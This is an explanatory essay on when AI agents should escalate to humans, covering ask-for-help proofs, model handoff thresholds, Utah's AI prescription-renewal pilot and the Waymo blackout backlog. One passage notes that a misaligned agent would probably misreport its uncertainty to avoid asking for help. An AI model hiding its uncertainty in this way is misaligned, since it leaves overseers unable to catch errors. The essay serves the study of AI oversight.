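Suppose an agent controls a pump, and its list has two entries: keep running at 60 degrees and shut down at 90. A temperature is "close enough" to an entry if it is within 2 degrees of it.

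- At 61 degrees, the learning method proposes to keep running. The entry at 60 supports this, so the agent acts.
- At 75 degrees, it again proposes to keep running, but the nearest entry for that action is 15 degrees away. The agent asks, the operator keeps the pump running, and 75 joins the list. At 76 degrees the agent can act alone.
- At 89 degrees, it proposes to keep running. The entry at 90 is close but has the opposite action, so the agent asks.

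The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. The permitted distance shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, so that the total extra risk still approaches zero. This aim is stricter than that of the conformal method for household robots, which accepts a chosen rate of failure.

The refund agent's permissions are fixed, so it refers a return on day 34 every time, even if employees have approved a hundred like it. The pump agent needs to ask about 75 degrees only once, because each answer adds to the list of situations in which it may take an action, though its set of actions stays the same.

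A shop would need to supervise that growth to some extent. An employee who refunds a late return after a customer's hospital stay may not have meant to let the agent decide the next such case. Written limits also make a simple measure of distance unsuitable. Days 30 and 31 are only one day apart, but the agent may give a refund on day 30 and not on day 31. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. For an agent with a written procedure, the measure would have to place cases on opposite sides of a limit far apart too.

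The algorithm also needs to measure distance perfectly, which real systems can't do. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations were no better than chance at deciding when an expert should take over. Asking for help whenever the agent's most likely action had a low probability worked better, though only moderately well.

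### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 proof compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not account for better situations the mentor might have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removed this limitation. In its simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that takes the second action and then acts as well as it can would look faultless if judged only on the situations it reached.

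The extension instead compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. The agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Its average reward per round provably approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking for help approaches zero.

The main step is to show that if an algorithm guarantees a total extra risk of at most R in the catastrophe problem, its total reward over T rounds falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R, where each round's reward is between 0 and 1. If R is 0.001 and there are 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 10 out of a possible 10,000. This limit holds because an agent that stays close enough to the mentor's choices also tends to reach the situations the mentor would have reached.

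The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can approach zero very slowly, however. Without constant factors, the worst-case limit over a million rounds is about 3% of rounds when one number describes each situation, 53% when it takes ten numbers, and 93% when it takes a hundred. A real agent might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with past examples could reduce the questions considerably, since the agent in the proof begins with none. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

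### Handing over partway through a task

The pump agent asks about one action and then continues its task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, by Nadeem Shaikh, deals with an agent that hands the rest of its task to a stronger model. Shaikh treats the handoff as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches evidence arrive and chooses when to stop and act on it.

The weaker model works through T steps. After each one, a program updates B, the estimated probability that the final answer will be right. The program estimates B from signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and it learns from past runs how those signals relate to success.

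Let κ be the cost of a step, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, and q the probability that the stronger model is right. At step t, handing over has a lower expected cost than finishing alone when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The last term is the earlier example's allowance for remaining steps. It is largest at the start, but handing over that early can be a mistake, because the formula leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding.

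In a simulation with 40 low-cost steps, the formula's threshold started at 0.83, although the weaker model was right only 60% of the time overall. The agent handed over 68% of its tasks, many of them after one step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The best policy, computed backwards from the last step, handed over only 40% and got 96.0% right at a lower cost. Its threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step, then jumped to 0.75. Shaikh proves that if the signals at different steps are independent given the outcome, the best policy always uses a threshold on B at each step. The threshold can rise or fall over time, depending on how costly and informative the steps are.

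All of this relies on B being accurate. Shaikh proves that, for an agent using the formula's threshold, errors in B raise the expected cost of the decision by no more than

L × the average size of the error in B.

If a wrong answer costs $20 and the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the extra cost is at most $2 per decision. The overconfident refund agent, whose estimate was off by 0.1, wasted $1.60 on one case, which is within this bound. At other thresholds, the bound has an extra term.

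The worst errors come from tasks that look likely to succeed but fail. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation show the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

### A small test with real models

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could hand tasks over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%.

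Shaikh made three predictions before running the test. One was that handing over midway would beat checking finished answers with the same amount of generated text. This was correct, and handing over midway needed about 30% fewer tokens (words and word fragments) to solve 75% of the tasks. This count treats the two models' tokens as equally expensive, so it doesn't measure the saving in money. Shaikh also correctly predicted that B would get better at separating successes from failures as the work went on. At the start B was barely better than a coin toss, which is a reason not to hand over too early. Shaikh didn't test the third prediction, that the advantage of handing over midway would shrink as calibration got worse.

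The test used one pair of fairly weak models and ran once. It also used a constant threshold, so it did not try the policy that did best in the simulation. Some separate evidence suggests that timing matters. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) compared handovers at a fixed step with handovers timed to each task, at similar cost, on 274 simulated household tasks. Adapting the timing raised the number solved from 137 to 159. The exact step seemed to matter less, since nearby steps could work as well.

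### Mentors who err, mentors who are slow and agents that avoid asking

Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but they prove only that the agent will do about as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches 5% too. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent. An error can also spread through the growing list. If an operator wrongly keeps the pump running at 85 degrees, the agent may do the same at 84 and 86 without asking. The proofs assume a mentor with one fixed policy, so they don't cover a tired operator who answers differently in the evening.

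Shaikh's formula assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every task, but tasks that a weak model fails tend to be hard for a strong one too. In the programming test, the large model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the small model had failed. An agent that used the 81% figure would overestimate the benefit of handing tasks over.

The proofs also require the mentor to answer before the agent has to act. A real mentor may take minutes, and Plaut argues that the agent then needs a cautious way to wait, such as doing nothing. Waiting safely is easy for an agent handling a refund and much harder for one driving in traffic. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) shows that an agent without a mentor can still learn by acting in fairly familiar situations and abstaining in very unfamiliar ones. The proof requires abstaining to be safe.

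The algorithms ask whenever their rule requires it, but a trained model may not. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He responds that the method belongs in training, where developers would make the agent unsure of its true objective and so give it a reason to ask, but this helps only if the training succeeds.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that gets help whether or not it is willing to ask. It receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects to have little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. If the value it expects falls below a set level, an override gives control to a mentor. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn. Ebtekar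 and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, and that certain simple kinds of event happen for the first time only if a mentor causes them. But the proof concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and the agent still needs mentors who are safe and available.

For a restricted agent built on a language model, the nearest practical equivalent is a filter outside the model that escalates any case too far from the approved list. The filter could still fail if it relies on a misleading description of the case written by the model.

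## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

A filter outside the model needs an approved list to check cases against. Utah has such a list for an AI system that renews prescriptions. In January 2026, the state began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company. It was the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

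The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive particular rules for one company for a limited time. Under it, the state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its agreement. The patient chooses a medicine from a list, answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

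### What the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

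The system first checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. It then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer version with a different dose or schedule. Next it asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and any blood tests the medicine requires. It approves the renewal if its guidelines support one and otherwise escalates the case.

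If the system can't identify the patient or read the label, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support, rather than referring the patient to a physician. A referral might be better, because a patient whose photograph is blurred may still need an ordinary renewal.

Published counts of the drugs on the list range from 190 to 192. The agreement has 192 numbered entries, with each combination product listed separately. The state later removed two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so 190 remain. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also gives a total of 190, but its tables contain 191 drugs. They include both removed drugs and omit a lidocaine patch that the agreement lists.

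### Escalation and review

The safety plan attached to the agreement has three automatic triggers for escalation. The system must refer a case to a physician if:

- its clinical complexity exceeds a predetermined safety threshold,
- the information conflicts, or
- the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing complications.

The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can send any of them back to a physician.

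Anyone with the log can check whether a renewal was for a listed drug, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular case should have crossed the complexity threshold, because the agreement doesn't define it.

Physicians review the system's work less closely as the pilot progresses:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
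| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and overall performance each year |

Every month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with each type of decision. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns about, and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases. The separate agreement rates make it possible to calculate referral recall, the share of cases needing escalation that the system did escalate. Physicians' agreement with escalations alone would not show how many cases the system should have escalated but didn't.

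### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

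Out of every 100 requests, that makes:

| | Physician thought a referral was needed | Physician thought it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| System escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| System recommended renewal | 6.5 | 65.5 |

The 6.5 renewals count as missed referrals because the physician would not approve them without more information. Referral precision, the share of referrals that were needed, is 19.3/28, or 69%. Referral recall, the share of needed referrals that the system made, is 19.3/(19.3 + 6.5), or 75%, so the system recommended renewal in a quarter of the cases that a physician thought needed more attention.

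A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found it appropriate to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If one physician's approval is enough, only 3% of the 72 renewals were missed referrals, or 2.2 per 100 requests. Recall then rises to 19.3/(19.3 + 2.2), or 90%. Precision stays at 69%, because the published figures include no second opinion on the escalations.

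The 90% is a favourable estimate, because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first ones had questioned, which could only reduce the number of missed referrals. If they had also examined the 65.5 renewals that the first physicians approved, they might have objected to some. But the 75% may be too harsh, because physicians differ among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

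Whether the system looks overcautious, as the state describes it, also depends on the reviewer. By the first physicians' judgements, it made 8.7 needless referrals and missed 6.5 necessary ones, which is fairly even. Needless referrals outnumber missed ones by four to one only when the second opinions are used. Even that ratio doesn't necessarily mean the system is too cautious, since a missed referral may do far more harm than a needless one.

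### What the figures leave out

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. This matters most for the escalations, because they make up little more than a quarter of the cases. If the sample had 250 requests, for instance, 70 would be escalations, and the 69% precision would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits when they agree with its system. They also judged decisions that the system had already made, which may have encouraged them to agree. The state has since begun an independent review.

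A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent fainting spell, the system would have no record of it, the reviewer wouldn't know about it, and the renewal would count as correct. Some listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. But Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. True recall could therefore be lower than either estimate, and adding reviewers who work from the same information wouldn't reveal it.

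Access to the patient's health record would help with this. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. The slides for the licensing board later listed improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The results also come from a phase in which a physician had to approve every prescription, so a missed referral didn't by itself send a patient a medicine they shouldn't have had. The data measure how good the system's recommendations were, but not what happens to patients when prescriptions are renewed without a physician's approval.

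The figures also don't show what share of all renewal requests the list could handle. Patients choose from the list, so someone who takes an unlisted drug may never make a request, and the 28% excludes that person.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. But those hard stops don't prevent someone from tricking the system into renewing a listed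 drug.

### Should renewal be on the menu at all?

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued mainly that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, they warned, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, has said that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed.

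The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It invited the board to review the results. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

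Other organisations sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in May that the state can't safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative task. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the board to raise concerns and urge it to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and adherence to established standards of practice.

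The state's reply is convincing for phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, when prescriptions go out before any physician looks at them. The board's objection is also about more than how well the system escalates. If every renewal needs a clinician's judgement, renewal shouldn't be one of the AI's permitted procedures, even if the system is better calibrated. Doctronic takes the opposite view in its proposal, arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions, which an AI could do as well.

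One way to settle this would be to have physicians examine a sample of the same patients, using their full records, and count how often they would change the treatment. The comparison should also include patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. After three months, the state office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

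The state accepts the needless referrals for now. "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," the office wrote alongside the five-month results. It eventually wants fewer of them, to improve access to care. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

If tuning turned half of the 8.7 needless referrals per 100 requests into renewals and changed nothing else, precision would rise from 69% to 82%. But if it also turned one in ten of the 19.3 needed referrals into renewals, the number missed would rise from 2.2 to 4.1, even by the more favourable count. The state would need to see recall as well as precision before accepting such a change.

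### Correcting the list instead of the model

The two drugs the state removed were butalbital, which was on the list as part of a combination headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The FAQ gives no reason, but both drugs have well-known risks. Butalbital is a barbiturate and can cause dependence, and flecainide can itself trigger dangerous heart rhythms.

Removing a drug corrects the list of drugs the system may renew without changing the model. Once flecainide was removed, every request to renew it was out of scope, so the system no longer had to judge whether a particular patient could safely continue it. Retraining the model to be more careful with flecainide might have changed how it handled other heart drugs, and physicians would have had to test it again. Removing the drug requires only a check that the system has stopped renewing it.

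Removing flecainide from the list means that patients who could have renewed it safely must now see a physician too. Removal also suits only problems specific to particular drugs. Missing laboratory results affect many medicines on the list, and removing all those medicines would make the service much less useful. Requiring patients to upload a recent test result before renewing levothyroxine would be a more precise correction.

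The company also hopes to add injectable drugs to the list, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah must approve changes to the plan in writing, so each addition at least requires a decision that someone can question.

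The state has also changed how the system advances to phase two. Originally, it could advance after physicians had reviewed its decisions for 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. Under the old rule, the system could have advanced to phase two for antidepressants after reviews that included 200 routine blood-pressure renewals and hardly any antidepressants. The new rule reduces that risk, but even if physicians found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

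### The pilot at the end of 2026

In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER reported that patients had made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the system had recommended renewal in the first five months. The two figures may count different things, since some patients probably gave up or failed the identity check before the system reached a recommendation. If so, the 72% greatly overstates the share of patients who get a renewal.

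Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now conducting the independent review. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is just over 2% if the reviewers examined nearly 600 renewals, and more if they examined fewer. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events.

Perrone reported that the company expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state's FAQ does not mention such a move. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250. The agreement's first term ended in October, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the pilot has continued.

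Low volume would also weaken the checks in phase three. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is fewer than 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most about seven a month. With a 3% error rate, reviewers would find an error roughly once every five months, and the system could get worse for a long time before anyone noticed. Reviewing a larger sample would be practical at this volume.

Utah has approved other pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Legion Health and August AI also renew existing prescriptions. Legion's system must escalate if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its decisions in the first 250 requests and more than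 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement listed how often physicians concurred as a benchmark but set no figure. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both miss Legion's standard, if the state calculates the rates the same way.

In October, Nolla Health announced that it could use AI to issue first prescriptions, starting with acne treatment (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The system may prescribe only certain medicines applied to the skin. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. In the first stage, two independent physicians check every prescription. To move past this stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases".

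Nolla's requirements differ for the two reasons for referral. The system may disagree with physicians on clinical judgement in up to 5% of its cases, but it must identify every patient whom the rules exclude, which means 100% recall on out-of-scope cases. A program can enforce the age limit if it has the patient's correct age. The severity limit is harder to enforce, because someone or something has to judge the acne before a program can compare the score with 3.5.

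## Robotaxis waiting for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. As a standard procedure, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. But a car sometimes also sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it could cross, and it stood still until someone answered. Such a wait can hold up the cars behind, whereas a patient can usually wait a day for a physician to answer a prescription renewal request.

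Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as an extra precaution when its service was new. Utah likewise accepts overcaution in its prescription system because the system is new. Many of the cars' requests were probably unnecessary, since their procedure already covered dark signals.

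### What happened that evening

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state's utilities commission. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

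The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops, not cars. According to the filing, only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest, which fits the SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals.

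At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

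### Why the requests piled up

A hypothetical company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each sends a help request about once every 50 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute. Its 20 reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 40 a minute and are idle half the time. If the requests are independent, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the reviewers will quickly catch up.

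In a blackout, each car sends requests three times as often, so 60 arrive every minute. The reviewers can answer only 40 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. Even if requests then fell back to 20 a minute, the reviewers would need another half hour to clear the queue.

A company that looked only at its average referral rate would miss this risk. An hour of blackout adds 2,400 requests to a month's total of about 860,000, or less than 0.3%. The company can safely base staffing on the average only if requests are independent, and a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once. A faulty batch of kettles could similarly send the refund agent's reviewers many requests at once, although those customers could wait safely.

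The example overstates the queue in one respect, because waiting cars don't make new requests. With only 1,000 cars, the queue would level off when about a third were waiting, since the rest would make just 40 requests a minute. Cars making new requests would then wait about eight minutes.

But stationary cars can also block other cars, which may then need help themselves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that this happened between some robotaxis. Staff who answer requests strictly in order may therefore give a car permission to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer. Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

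### What a car should do while it waits

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before staff answer, so most requests don't delay a car for long. Waymo had apparently planned better for a lost connection than for a slow reply. A car that loses its connection to the staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but the cars waiting at dark signals were still connected, and they stayed at the junction when no answer came.

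A time limit would fix part of this. If nobody answered within, say, 30 seconds, the car would treat the connection as lost and look for somewhere to pull over. The limit could be longer for a car that is already parked. In gridlock there may be nowhere to pull over, so the company also needs to stop sending cars into the area.

A "minimal risk condition" is engineers' term for the stable state that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for how safe that state must be. In his view, a car qualifies as level 4, meaning it needs no human driver within its operating area, if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

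Stopping on the spot can itself be dangerous. On 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Several other vehicles rear-ended them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

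By September, the service had partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts, but Baidu had not published a specific cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A draft mandatory Chinese standard would require cars to handle such situations on their own when the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

### Waymo's changes and what it withheld

Waymo made two changes to address the surge. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark signals, so one human decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. An alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the invented example, the queue would reach 1,100 requests in that time if arrivals stayed at 60 a minute. If an alert led staff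 to end the surge after five minutes, the queue would reach only 100, a wait of two and a half minutes.

Fewer checks could also mean more unsafe crossings. The risk depends on how often staff had told cars not to cross, a figure Waymo has not published. If staff almost always approved crossings, the checks had prevented few mistakes.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and told the city's supervisors that it had also improved training for its emergency hotline and set up a triage system for operational problems. According to SFCTA, its representatives declined to disclose:

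- how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- the ratio of remote staff to cars
- when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster

At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the count of stops three weeks later.

According to the letter to Markey's office, about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. If all 70 could answer requests about dark signals in 30 seconds each, they would clear 140 a minute. The 829 cars would exceed that only if each asked more than once every six minutes on average. It therefore seems likely that many agents were busy or not certified for these requests, that answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or that the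 cars asked very often. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't tell which. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout appeared to expose an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the slow suspension of service. But the rule that kept cars at junctions until someone answered was part of their design, so better management alone would not have removed the danger.

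### New rules and later incidents

California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026). The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet.

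These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but the 30-second limit doesn't apply to requests from the cars. The California State Assembly's summary of the rules lists training and licence requirements for remote assistants, but no minimum number of assistants.

Companies must now report each "immobilization" to the DMV, but the definition covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it. More than 96% of the two-minute stops in the blackout would not count, because those cars drove on by themselves. The utilities commission collects data on such stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. A future backlog could therefore hold up hundreds of cars with few of the stops appearing in the DMV's reports.

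Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which could increase requests for human confirmation and damage the phone network at the same time.

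Waymo took a different precaution for a storm in November 2026. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at around 11 am on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that robotaxis still got stuck and caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck, but each remaining car still has to recognise water that it shouldn't enter.

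California had barred Waymo from its freeways a week earlier, after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes one incident in which three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. Those cars drove on where they should have stopped, the opposite of the fault in the blackout. A company that reduces its cars' requests for help therefore also needs to check that the cars still stop when they should.

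### Referring less when reviewers are busy

The refund agent's cost threshold of 80% is based on a fixed cost of $4 per referral. If waiting costs another 50 cents a minute, a 15-minute queue raises the cost to $11.50 and lowers the threshold to 42.5%, so the agent should decide more of the uncertain cases itself.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for a system that can either accept a language model's answer or send the question to a queue of experts. Each referral takes up an expert's time and delays every case behind it, so the best confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls as the queue grows. In their main tests, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting case 0.03 per round. The experts completed a review in about a third of the rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should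 refer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With it, their formula gives a threshold of 69% in the last round if the queue is empty, and 35% if four cases are waiting.

The researchers tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions. When expert reviews were slow, it generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue, and when experts answered immediately, it did about as well.

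The system also had to estimate the model's reliability using only the cases it referred. With simple averages, a few lucky answers could push the estimate too high, and the system could then stop referring the cases that would have corrected it. Saketos and colleagues avoided this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews had come in.

Another approach limits each reviewer's workload directly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as one day's work, and caps how many each person can review per batch. It notes that work balanced over a month may not be balanced each day. For robotaxis, even a one-day batch is too long, because reviewers who handle a reasonable number of requests by midnight may still have been overwhelmed at 5 pm.

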